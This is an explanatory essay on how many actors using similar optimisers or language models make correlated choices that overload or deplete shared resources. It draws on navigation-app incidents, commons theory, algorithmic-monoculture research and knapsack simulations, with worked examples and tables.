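# When many actors rely on the same optimising system: uniform choices, shared resources and whether diversity helps

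## What goes wrong when everyone makes the same good choice?

Many people and firms now leave some of their choices to an optimiser, a system that searches for the option that scores highest on a stated goal. A route planner looks for the quickest road, a purchasing program for the cheapest supplier, and a charging app for the hour when electricity costs least. Advice that is right for each user alone can still be bad for the users as a group, because most options depend on something limited. A road can carry only so many cars an hour, a haulier has a fixed number of lorries, and a fishing ground holds a limited number of fish. Each of these is a shared resource, meaning that many actors draw on it and one actor's use leaves less, or worse service, for the others. The actors may be people, firms or software agents, as long as each chooses for itself.

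A small case from Denver shows much of what can go wrong. In June 2019 a crash held up traffic on Peña Boulevard, the road to the city's airport, and Google Maps offered drivers a detour. CBS News' *Google Maps Mishap* (2019) follows one of them, Connie Monsees, whose estimated journey fell from 43 minutes to 23 with the detour. It ran down a dirt road that rain had turned to mud. Some cars could not get through, and about 100 more got stuck behind them. Monsees had seen the other cars on the dirt road and assumed it was passable. Presumably most of those drivers were following the same advice, in which case their presence was no evidence that the road was passable.

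Crowding only partly explains that case, because mud stopped the first few cars. It explains nearly all of a more recent one. In September 2026 Google Maps wrongly showed Scotland's A9, a main road north from Perth, as closed. *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) relays a BBC report that the app sent drivers onto a single-lane road, where two-way traffic overwhelmed the road and several people had to reverse out. Crowding can also happen without an error. The San Francisco radio station KALW (2017) described a shortcut from the navigation app Waze that made sense for any one driver but slowed the main road for everybody else and left the Waze users queueing at the same traffic light.

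### Overload and depletion

Overload occurs when demand exceeds what a resource can serve at that moment, and it ends when demand falls, as a traffic jam does. Depletion occurs when use exceeds a stock or its regrowth, so that less remains later. In *Reformulating the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2000) illustrated the difference with fisheries, which can suffer from both. Boats may get in each other's way within one season, and they may also take so many fish that they destroy the stock.

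Overload and depletion can occur independently, as an invented example shows. Suppose a stock of 1,000 tonnes of fish regrows by a tenth each year. A fleet that takes 100 tonnes a year can continue indefinitely, even if every boat sails on the same morning and half of them wait for hours at the quay. A fleet that takes 150 tonnes a year, so evenly spaced that no boat ever waits, runs out of fish in the twelfth year. Spreading demand over more hours or more options can therefore remove the peaks that cause overload without reducing the total use that causes depletion.

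The classic account of depletion is the ecologist Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which describes a pasture open to all, where each herdsman decides whether to add one more animal. The owner keeps everything the animal earns, but all the herdsmen share the damage from extra grazing. Suppose there are ten herdsmen, and the animal is worth 1 to its owner but does 2 worth of damage to the pasture. The owner bears a tenth of the damage, 0.2, and gains 0.8 overall, while the group as a whole loses 1. Every herdsman makes the same calculation, so the herd grows until the pasture fails. Hardin thought that war, poaching and disease could delay this for centuries by keeping the numbers of people and cattle down.

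A herdsman gains by adding an animal whatever the others do, so overgrazing can happen without an optimiser and without anyone misjudging the neighbours. For the Denver drivers, though, the dirt road was worth taking only if few others took it, and anyone who had known about the other hundred cars would have stayed on the boulevard. Game theorists call this anti-coordination, meaning that actors do best by choosing differently from one another. Crowding should be easier to cure than overgrazing, because the actors would gladly spread out if they knew how, whereas a herdsman who understands the whole situation still has a reason to add the animal.

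Hardin's prediction also rests on assumptions that often fail. According to Ostrom, the conventional theory, of which Hardin became the best-known proponent, assumes that users are all alike, look only to short-term profit, have complete information, never talk to each other and make no effort to change the rules. The theory predicts well where these assumptions roughly hold, and many scholars took the collapse of the California sardine fishery as confirmation. It predicts much less well where users can talk and make rules. Ostrom reports a comparison of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal, some run by farmers and some by a government agency. The farmers' systems were in better repair, delivered more water and grew more food, after adjustment for size, terrain and the number of farmers. Because the comparison is a regression on existing systems, it cannot rule out that farmers kept the ones that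 were easier to run in some unmeasured way. But in laboratory experiments, too, people who face a commons problem come much closer to the best use of the resource when they can discuss it.

Users of the same app mostly cannot talk to each other, and they do not know who the others are or how many are heading for the same exit. In this respect they look more like Hardin's herdsmen than Nepalese farmers.

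### Concentration and correlation

Overload can happen in two ways that people often confuse. One is concentration, where a large share of choices falls on a few options and raises their average load. The other is correlated choice, where choices tend to go the same way at the same time, so total demand fluctuates more.

Suppose 1,000 firms each need a lorry every day and can choose from ten hauliers. If each firm independently picks the same favourite with probability one half, that haulier receives 500 orders on an average day. The standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical day strays from the average, is only about 16. Orders are heavily concentrated on one haulier, but they are so steady that 550 lorries would almost always be enough. Now suppose all 1,000 firms follow the same ranking each morning, and the ranking puts a randomly chosen haulier on top each day. Each haulier still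 averages 100 orders a day, as it would if the firms spread themselves evenly, but it gets none on roughly nine days in ten and 1,000 on the tenth. These swings would not be visible in the annual accounts, which would show ten equal market shares.

A standard formula captures the second effect. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, derive it to help explain why language-model agents drawing on one limited supply might overload it. Let N actors each request one unit with probability p, and let r be the correlation between any two of them: 0 if they decide independently, 1 if they always decide alike. Average demand is Np whatever the value of r. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is

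variance = Np(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)r)

Each actor's own decision contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the total, so N actors contribute Np(1 − p). Each actor also pairs with N − 1 others, and every such pairing adds r × p(1 − p). In a large crowd the pairings far outnumber the actors, so a correlation that looks negligible between two actors can account for most of the variance.

With N = 1,000 and p = 0.1, average demand is always 100 units. The table gives the capacity needed to meet demand three standard deviations above that average.

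| Correlation r | Standard deviation | Capacity needed | Spare above the average | Capacity in use on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 9.5 | about 128 | about 28 | 78% |
| 0.05 | about 68 | about 303 | about 203 | 33% |
| 1 | 300 | 1,000 | 900 | 10% |

A correlation of 0.05 would be hard to notice by watching any two actors, but it multiplies the spare capacity the owner needs by seven. Two thirds of everything the owner has built is then idle on an average day.

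Even this estimate may be too optimistic, because the formula gives the standard deviation of demand but not the shape of its distribution. Suppose the 1,000 actors decide independently in nineteen rounds out of twenty, and in the twentieth they all copy a single decision. The correlation between any two of them is exactly 0.05 and the standard deviation is 68, as in the table. Yet raising capacity from 128 to 303 would barely help. A capacity of 128 is plenty when the actors decide independently, and in one round out of 200 all 1,000 make a request at once, which is more than any practical margin could cover.

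Adding more actors does not help either if their choices are correlated. Large systems are normally designed on the assumption that individual demands average out, so no electricity company builds for the moment when every customer switches on every appliance. With a million independent actors and p = 0.1, average demand is 100,000 and the standard deviation is 300, or 0.3% of the average. With a correlation of r = 0.05, the standard deviation is about 67,000, or two thirds of the average, which is practically the same proportion as with a thousand actors.

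### Why the same system need not mean the same choice

Mori and Johnson trace the problem to actors that apply similar deterministic reasoning to the same recent history. Sharing a system is not enough to cause it. If all 1,000 actors run an identical program that makes a request with probability 0.1, using a fresh random draw for each actor, r is still 0.

A crude rule shows the mechanism. Suppose capacity is 120 units and each of 1,000 actors makes a request only if demand was below capacity in the previous round. After a quiet round, all 1,000 make a request. They see the overload and all stay away from the next round, which leaves it empty, so they all make a request again in the round after that. Each actor is responding sensibly to accurate information, but demand alternates between 0 and 1,000 for as long as they follow the rule.

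When four actors share two units of supply and each tosses a fair coin to decide whether to request one, three or more make a request in 5 rounds out of 16, an overload rate of about 31%. If all four instead follow the same deterministic rule that has them request a unit half the time, average demand is still two units, but they overload the supply in 50% of rounds and leave it unused in the rest.

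Random choices spread actors out only if they are made independently. Programs produce random numbers from a starting value, or seed, so a thousand copies with the same seed will all get the same result. Actors can do without randomness if their circumstances differ enough. For example, two drivers with the same route planner but different destinations will rarely meet. An operator can also spread its users on purpose. A Waze spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times' *California Commute* (2015) that the app sends people by a variety of routes to avoid causing congestion itself, though that is the company's own account.

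Independent draws also don't correct average demand that is too high. Mori and Johnson consider three actors sharing one unit of supply. If each makes a request with probability p = 1/3, average demand equals supply, and overload occurs in 7 rounds out of 27, or 26%. A lower probability would bring fewer overloads but more waste. Now suppose each actor earns a point for requesting when there turns out to be room or for staying away when there doesn't. The expected number of winners is 3p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2, where the overload rate is 50%. So a group can randomise with no correlation and still overload its supply nearly twice as often because someone tuned the probability to the actors' scores instead of the capacity.

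### How to measure diversity

Solution diversity is the spread of options that actors choose when they face the same problem. Researchers measure it in several ways, and one example can illustrate four of them. Sixteen buyers choose among five suppliers, and the suppliers receive 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 of the orders.

The agreement rate is the probability that two independent actors give the same answer. With these shares, it is the chance that both pick the largest supplier (a half times a half), plus the chance that both pick the next largest (a quarter times a quarter), and so on down the list, which comes to 0.34. For a single question, this is the same calculation as the Herfindahl index, the sum of squared shares that competition authorities use to judge how concentrated a market is. The authorities usually express shares as percentages, which gives about 3,359 instead of 0.34.

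The top three suppliers received 14 of the 16 orders, a share of 87.5%. To calculate entropy, we multiply each supplier's share by its base-2 logarithm, add up the results and drop the minus sign. This gives 1.88 bits, which is the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to find out which supplier a buyer picked. Entropy gives more weight to rarely chosen options than the Herfindahl index does.

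| How the orders fall | Agreement rate and Herfindahl index | Entropy | Top-three share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to one supplier | 1.00 | 0 bits | 100% |
| 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 | 0.34 | 1.88 bits | 87.5% |
| Evenly over five suppliers | 0.20 | 2.32 bits | 60% |

These numbers can easily mislead when orders from different days are pooled. The customers of the ten hauliers all follow the same daily ranking, so the agreement rate within each day is 1. Over a long run of orders, however, the Herfindahl index is near 0.1, the lowest value possible with ten options, because different hauliers rank first on different days. Detecting a stampede therefore requires comparing answers to the same question at the same time.

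Actors can also agree often when their choices are barely correlated. When 1,000 actors each make a request with probability 0.1, any two of them agree in 82% of rounds even if they are independent, mostly because both stay away. If the correlation r between their choices is 0.05, they agree in 82.9%. A researcher could easily dismiss that difference of less than one percentage point as noise, but the same correlation raises the standard deviation of demand sevenfold.

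All four measures also leave out capacity. A supplier that can serve twenty buyers can handle eight choosing it at once, however high the Herfindahl index is, but a supplier with no stock can't serve even one.

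## Why do separate actors who rely on similar systems choose alike?

Algorithmic monoculture is the reliance of many actors on the same algorithm, or on algorithms built from the same parts. The term comes from farming, where a single pest can ruin a region's harvest if every field holds the same crop. Monoculture is one cause of homogenisation, in which the choices of separate actors become more alike, but choices can also converge without it. It is useful to distinguish the causes because a remedy for one may not address another.

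### Four routes to the same answer

The most benign reason separate actors choose alike is that they are all right. If one haulier really is the cheapest, a hundred competent purchasing programs will all find it, even if their makers shared no code. Agreement also rises as programs become more accurate. Suppose two programs independently answer questions with four options, and a program that errs picks one of the three wrong options at random. If each is right 60% of the time, they agree on 41% of the questions. If each is right 90% of the time, they agree on 81%. Buying from a different vendor therefore doesn't prevent this kind of uniformity, as long as all the vendors are good.

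Actors can also inherit the same error. When Google Maps wrongly showed the A9 as closed, every driver who relied on it got the same false information at once. Using different software does help here, provided it doesn't get its road closures from Google Maps.

Programs with quite different designs may still respond alike because they read the same data. Charging apps from ten makers that all look up one electricity tariff will find the same cheap hour, even when the tariff contains no errors. The philosopher Brian Hedden and the computer scientist Manish Raghavan note in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that rival hiring algorithms also tend to learn from overlapping datasets and to read the same résumés and LinkedIn profiles.

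Finally, actors may break ties the same way. Suppose two hauliers charge the same price, and every firm's purchasing program lists them alphabetically and takes the first. One haulier gets all the orders, although half the firms could have used the other at no extra cost. The same happens with near-optimal alternatives, which score almost as well as the best option, because a program that always takes the top score treats a difference of a penny like a difference of a hundred pounds. This kind of sameness should be the easiest to fix, since the programs could choose at random, separately for each firm.

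Identical tie-breaking can even be useful. Some school systems use a lottery to decide which pupils get into oversubscribed schools. They can draw one number per pupil for all schools or let each school hold its own draw. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that the single number gets more pupils into one of their top choices. A pupil with a good number goes to their favourite school and doesn't need a lucky draw anywhere else.

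### What a shared ranking costs two firms

In the standard model of algorithmic monoculture, from Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can observe it. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or buy a ranking from the only vendor. The vendor's algorithm is more accurate than the staff, but it gives both firms the same list, whereas the two firms' staff make independent mistakes.

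The two firms hire in random order. The first takes the top candidate on its list, and the second takes the highest-ranked candidate on its own list who is still available. Candidates are the scarce good, since each can work for only one firm.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 to whoever hires them. The example uses the Mallows model, a standard description of noisy rankings in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Each wrong pair divides a ranking's probability by 2 for staff and by 2.2 for the algorithm, so staff put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

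| The firm uses | Rival uses staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 124.1 | 122.7 |
| The algorithm | 128.2 | 123.9 |

A firm gains by buying the algorithm whether or not its rival does. If only one firm buys it, that firm rises to 128.2 and its rival drops to 122.7. The rival then buys it too and recovers to 123.9, but both firms end up slightly below the 124.1 they had when neither used the algorithm.

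The loss comes from repeated mistakes. The algorithm is less likely than either firm's staff to misrank the best candidate, but when it puts that candidate last, both firms pass the person over. If the firms use independent lists, the second may hire someone the first wrongly rejected. In the example, the best candidate goes unhired 12.4% of the time if both firms use the algorithm and 11.6% of the time if both rely on staff.

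Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm sets this trap, provided two conditions hold:

- When two independent and equally accurate lists disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must on average be better than the second candidate on that list.
- The firm that hires second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate list.

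The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the staff. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses this algorithm does better with its own staff. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where that firm would do equally well with either. But by the second condition, a firm using staff would do better if its rival used staff too, because a less accurate rival leaves better people behind. Both firms are therefore better off when both use staff than when both use the algorithm. This remains true if the algorithm improves slightly more, which is enough to make both firms choose it.

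The trap can be limited to a narrow range of accuracy. In the example, it exists only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, one of the firms would do better to keep its staff, and above it both firms gain from sharing the algorithm.

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are also small. With three candidates and normally distributed errors, the pair of firms loses about 4% in one case, and with three firms and four candidates the average value of a hire fell from 0.552 to 0.551. Under the Plackett-Luce model, another common description of rankings, sharing makes no difference. With 15 candidates and a particular distribution of errors, a firm does better with the same list as its rival than with an equally accurate list of its own. The theorem therefore shows that a more accurate shared system can make a group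 worse off, but how often this happens in real hiring has to be measured.

### Do shared parts produce shared failures?

Few companies use exactly the same ranking as all their competitors, but many of their systems share a vendor, a dataset or an underlying model. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, reported that 700 companies, including more than 30% of the Fortune 100, relied on the hiring vendor HireVue. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that systems with common components will fail the same people more often.

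To test this, they compared the number of people failed by every system with the number expected if the failures were independent. Suppose two lenders' models each misjudge 10% of people. If their mistakes were independent, both models would misjudge the same 1% of people. If both actually misjudge 3%, the ratio is 3. A ratio above 1 means that the systems fail the same people more often than they would if the failures were independent.

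Bommasani and colleagues tested the effect of shared training data using 1,000 German credit contracts and a US census survey of 3.6 million people. On each dataset, they trained models to make two or three predictions, such as whether somebody has a job or health insurance. Some groups of models learned from the same people's records, while others learned from different people in the same dataset. Shared records generally raised the ratio, though in some runs they made no difference or lowered it. The models' individual error rates hardly changed, so a company that checked only its own model would not have noticed the effect.

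Sharing a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that developers then adapt to many tasks, had less predictable effects. The researchers used three methods to build classifiers that detect earrings or necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They trained some from scratch, built some by adding a small final layer to the unchanged foundation model CLIP, and built others by adjusting all of CLIP's parameters. The classifiers trained from scratch had the most similar failures, although the hypothesis predicts that they should have the least similar. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that these classifiers, trained only on the celebrity photographs, all picked up the quirks of that collection, whereas CLIP had already learned from a far larger one.

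Among the classifiers that did use CLIP, those that left it unchanged had more similar failures than those that adjusted it, as predicted. A parallel test with text showed the same pattern. But in that test, a method that leaves 99.92% of the foundation model's parameters unchanged led to failures about as similar as those from a method that adjusts them all, so the number of shared parameters is apparently a poor predictor of shared mistakes.

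### How alike are today's language models?

A firm worried about monoculture might pick a different language model from its competitors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests how much difference that makes, using more than 350 models. Good models agree mostly because they are right, so the study counts how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

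| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. Models with the same base architecture also agreed more. More worryingly, accurate models made more similar errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Choosing another vendor may therefore provide less and less independence as models improve. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

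However, random guessing is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two students who had never met would also often choose the same one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, so the gap between 60% and 33% presumably reflects both flaws the models share and how tempting some wrong answers are.

Later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but on some of those a wrong answer got more votes.

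*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It lists overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes. But part of that correlation is unavoidable, because the error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common.

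Many requests have no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan or a metaphor. They scored the similarity of two answers by converting each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists, with 1 as the highest score. Answers from different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, while answers paired at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

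In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed that the random pairs scored low mostly because they were about different things. When they paired answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one that likens time to a river and one that likens it to a thief, the pairs already scored 0.70 to 0.72. The original pairs still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs, so some extra similarity remains after this correction. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, but nobody has yet measured how similar people's answers to these requests would be.

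Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from three companies for a metaphor about time. Of the 617 answers that settled on a single metaphor, 85.1% chose a river, so the agreement rate is at least 72%. It is hard to argue that a river is so much better than every other metaphor, so the models seem to be breaking a tie in the same way. If they had been choosing between hauliers in the same proportions, one haulier would have received about 525 of the 617 orders.

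Rewording the request can at least partly change this habit. Across twelve topics, the best rewordings cut the most common idea's share of the answers researchers could classify from 48% to about 35%. This result doesn't show whether models also vary their choices more when rewarded for doing so.

Whether models agree "too much" is itself disputed. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that the answer depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares. That seems right for diagnosing what is wrong with the models, but it matters much less to someone who runs a shared resource. A haulier with 100 lorries and 525 orders is overloaded whether the customers' programs share a flaw, chose the same misleadingly attractive option or all correctly found the lowest price.

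### How many providers are there?

AI use is concentrated, although the figures depend heavily on which businesses are counted. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August 2026 survey in which 162 enterprises named the main platform on which they build and run software agents. OpenAI had 53 of them, Google 39 and Anthropic 18, or 68% in total. Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and bills, has data on more than 70,000 US businesses. *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of that data, puts Anthropic first in July 2026 with almost 44%, ahead of OpenAI with almost 40%. Ramp's customers lean towards technology, and its figures miss large companies that manage their spending elsewhere.

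The survey's numbers imply that two enterprises picked at random would name the same platform at least 18% of the time. If a common provider were the only reason firms made the same mistakes, many pairs of firms would therefore not share them. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that firms avoid shared mistakes less often than that. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting providers or model families may overstate how diverse a group of models is, and that one has to measure how the models behave. Market shares also don't show how many purchasing, routing or charging decisions firms have handed over, and the load on a shared resource depends on that number.

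### The case for monoculture

The most common complaint about monoculture is that it shuts the same people out everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated this with real résumés and let each firm interview the top quarter of its own ranking. About 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews if 20 firms ranked them at random, but around 20% got none when each firm used a randomly chosen language model.

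Hedden and Raghavan reply that what matters is who ends up with a job. If 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. A candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another once higher-ranked candidates have taken other jobs. Raghavan also co-wrote the hiring model, so he is partly defending monoculture against a worry that his own earlier work helped make prominent.

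The argument builds on *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023), which models many firms and many applicants. Each firm sees only an estimate of an applicant's value and makes offers to everyone above a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. Under monoculture all firms see the same estimate, whereas under polyculture each firm makes an independent one. The number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people go without a job in both cases.

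With many firms, polyculture benefits the firms more than it does in the two-firm model. Applicants need to clear the cutoff at only one firm, so whether they get a job depends on the highest estimate any firm makes of them. If extreme errors are rare enough, a strong applicant's highest estimate will almost always exceed a weak applicant's, and practically only the strongest applicants are hired. Hedden and Raghavan point out that if extreme errors are common, the highest estimate mostly reflects luck and this advantage disappears.

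Applicants, however, do better on average under monoculture. Anyone who clears the cutoff at one firm clears it at all of them and can take the job they like most. Monoculture also reduces the advantage of people who can send many applications. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, sending 30 applications instead of one made a match about seven times as likely when firms ranked at random, but only about twice as likely when all firms used the same model.

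Peng and Garg's theorem assumes that applicants' favourite firms are spread evenly at random, which rules out crowding on the applicants' side. That assumption is hard to justify for drivers who all want the same fast road. Their simulations support the same conclusion when applicants' tastes overlap, but the number of people who can get jobs in them is still limited to the number of places.

Hedden and Raghavan's strongest argument is that a shared system can draw on as much information as many separate ones. They simulated 1,000 candidates and compared three arrangements. In the first, all firms used a single noisy estimate of each candidate. In the second, each firm had its own estimate, and in the third, all firms used the average of those separate estimates. Firms that shared the average hired the best candidates, with the independent firms close behind and the firms that shared a single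 estimate further behind. As Hedden and Raghavan admit, it is doubtful that anyone could collect all those estimates in practice, since it might mean asking every hiring manager first.

Hedden and Raghavan also cite a theoretical bound on the loss when firms can choose freely between shared and independent rankings. Firms that each pursue their own interest still reach at least half of the best possible total. Hedden and Raghavan expect the loss to be much smaller than half outside of contrived cases, because a firm that finds good people whom everyone else overlooks has a reason to keep looking.

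Hedden and Raghavan concede more on exploration. If a system always recommends what has done best so far, its users may never find out that an option with an unlucky start was better. Separate groups that don't share their experience have several independent chances to find out. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, such groups identify the better of two options more often than one group with shared information does. Polyculture also beat ordinary monoculture in a hiring simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds. But when the shared system pooled everyone's initial information, it made better hires than the independent firms.

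Most of this defence depends on people becoming unavailable once they accept a job, so that the next firm has to move down its list. Many shared resources have no such limit. Nothing turned the hundredth car away from the dirt road in Denver, for example. Hedden and Raghavan note that firms may herd around the same candidates and fail to fill their posts, but they leave the effects of such congestion to other work. Averaging many estimates doesn't remove this problem either, because it gives everyone the same improved list with the same name at the top.

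## Does finding the best option faster use up shared resources sooner?

Dibakar Das (2021) argues in *Consequences of Optimality* that limited knowledge and computing power might protect resources that can run out. People with these limits settle for different suboptimal answers, so they draw on different resources. With enough computing power, they all find the same best answer and exhaust the resources it needs. Das therefore calls limited rationality a "blessing in disguise" for sustainability.

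Such limits are usually called bounded rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* contrasts it with the perfect rationality of economic theory, whose imaginary decision-maker knows all the options, foresees their consequences and can work out which is best.

Das imagines cooks who independently make pizzas from 26 ingredients, labelled a to z. The tastiest pizza uses a, e, i, o and u, but nobody knows this at the start. There are about 67 million ways to choose the ingredients, so most cooks settle for a decent recipe, and the five vowels last a long time. With better computers, most cooks would soon find the best recipe and the vowels would run out. This would happen even if prices stayed the same, unlike in the Jevons paradox, where more efficient production makes a resource cheaper and people respond by using more of it.

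### A knapsack with ten items

Das turned the example into a simulation based on the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to choose the items with the highest total value that fit in a sack of limited capacity. Each of 25 agents faces the same ten items and has a sack that holds half their combined weight. The agents don't communicate.

Each agent uses a genetic algorithm, a method of trial and error loosely modelled on evolution. It starts with 45 random packings and discards any that are too heavy. It then picks two of the rest at random, joins half of one to half of the other, and randomly adds or removes a few items. It repeats this until it has a new population of packings. The simulation runs for 2,000 of these rounds, called generations.

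Each of the ten items stands for a resource that does not regrow. In each generation, an agent uses up some of the resource for every item in its current packing, in an amount equal to that item's weight. Once the total use of a resource passes a threshold, no agent can use it again.

When all 25 agents pursue the best packing and find it, the most heavily used resource passes the threshold near generation 1,600. When some agents can search faster, this happens near generation 1,200. When most agents settle for a lesser packing, none of them reaches the best one, and use stays well below the threshold for all 2,000 generations.

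Das (2023), in *Several Consequences of Optimality*, also measured diversity as the entropy of the agents' packings. In the run where every agent pursued the best packing, entropy was 0.8 near generation 750 and much lower and almost constant after generation 975, when most agents had found that packing. By generation 750, these agents had used about 12 million units of the most-used resource, as much as the settling agents used in all 2,000 generations. Das suggests keeping entropy between 0.5 and 0.8, where the packings are already fairly good but still varied.

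The 2023 paper also varies how much value the agents will give up. Agents that accepted only the best packing consumed 30% more than agents that accepted 90% of its value. Raising the threshold from 80% to 90% added only about 7%, so most of the extra consumption came from pursuing the last 10% of value.

Yet an agent has little reason to stop at 90% on its own. Agents that found the best packing early could use it for longer, and the top half of the agents ended up with nearly 40% more than the bottom half. An agent that holds back gives up value, and the other 24 can still exhaust the resource, so the agent is in much the same position as Hardin's herdsman.

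### What happens when the agents spread out?

Das published the weights and values, so we can check what diversity does in this example. The calculations below use those numbers but do not appear in either paper.

Ten items allow 1,024 packings. The best one consists of items 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8 and is worth 261.96. Items 2, 4, 5, 8 and 10 together are worth 98.1% of that, and items 1, 5, 6, 8 and 10 are worth 97.1%. Suppose that 30 agents either all take the best packing or split evenly among these three packings. For each item, the last column of the table compares the best packing with the best one that leaves that item out.

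| Item | Weight | Uses if all take the best packing | Uses if the agents split | Value lost without the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 996 | 30 | 20 | 1.9% |
| 2 | 771 | 30 | 20 | 2.9% |
| 4 | 593 | 30 | 20 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 621 | 30 | 30 | 11.6% |
| 6 | 473 | 0 | 10 | none |
| 8 | 388 | 30 | 30 | 14.3% |
| 10 | 874 | 0 | 20 | none |

Splitting cuts demand for item 1 by a third and lowers the average value by only 1.6%, which is a good trade-off if item 1 is the scarce one. But the total weight used falls only about 1.4%, from 101,070 to 99,680, because most of the demand reappears at items 6 and 10. Diversity therefore mainly shifts consumption between items and reduces the total much less. The group also uses very slightly more weight per unit of value than before.

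More variety doesn't change this much. Fourteen packings are worth at least 90% of the best, and agents that spread evenly over all of them would halve the demand for item 1. They would lose 5.8% of their value and use 4.6% less weight in total. However, all fourteen packings contain items 5 and 8, which offer far more value for their weight than most of the others. If either of these is the item that runs out, this variety doesn't make it last longer. Entropy wouldn't reveal this problem, since it would rise from 0 to 3.8 bits while demand for items 5 and 8 stayed the same.

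Much of the protection that Das attributes to diversity must have come from the settling agents taking less. In the simulation, they used about 12 million units of the most-used resource, so they used at most 120 million units of all ten resources combined. With 25 agents and 2,000 generations, that is at most 2,400 units per packing, in a sack that holds 3,394. The settling agents therefore left at least 29% of each sack empty on average, whereas the best packing fills 99%.

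The result for agents content with 90% is doubtful for a similar reason. If insisting on the best packing raises use by 30%, stopping at 90% should lower it by 23%. But the lightest of the fourteen packings weighs only about an eighth less than the best one, so total use seems unlikely to fall that far. The figure makes more sense if it describes only the most-used resource, since half of the fourteen packings leave out item 1.

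### How much does speed matter?

Suppose a group uses *a* units of a scarce resource per round while it is searching and *b* units per round once it has found the best option. If the stock is *S* and the search takes *s* rounds, the search uses up *as* units and the remainder lasts (*S* − *as*)/*b* rounds. Provided the stock outlasts the search, it runs out after

*S*/*b* + *s*(1 − *a*/*b*) rounds.

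If people use a stock of 10,000 units at a rate of 4 per round while searching and 10 per round afterwards, cutting the search from 500 rounds to 100 makes the stock run out at round 1,060 instead of round 1,300. This is the effect in the simulation. But if they use 15 units per round while searching, the same cut delays exhaustion from round 750 to round 950. Finding the best option faster uses up a resource sooner only if the best option needs more of it than what people would otherwise have done.

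A simulation of learning agents gives an independent example of the harmful case. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) let a group of agents learn by trial and error to collect apples, which regrow only where other apples remain nearby. As the agents got better at collecting, they stripped the trees, and at the low point they gathered less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

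The formula also implies that a faster search can't bring exhaustion forward by more than the time it saves. In Das's simulation that can be hundreds of generations, because every generation of searching is also a round of consumption. That assumption is reasonable for a cook who has to bake a pizza to taste it, but much less so for a purchasing program, which can compare thousands of suppliers before ordering from one.

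The agents are also very slow. They combine packings at random, with no preference for valuable ones, and in 23 generations they examine more candidates than there are possible packings, though with many repeats. Das assumes that they can't use dynamic programming, an exact method that the paper uses to check the answer. Modern exact solvers take almost no time. *Solving Hard Instances from Knapsack and Bounded Knapsack Problems* (2026), for example, reports an average of about 0.03 milliseconds for one class of problems with 100 items. Making such a solver faster wouldn't exhaust shared resources noticeably sooner. Giving it to firms that had never used one might, because they would move from a poor option to the best one.

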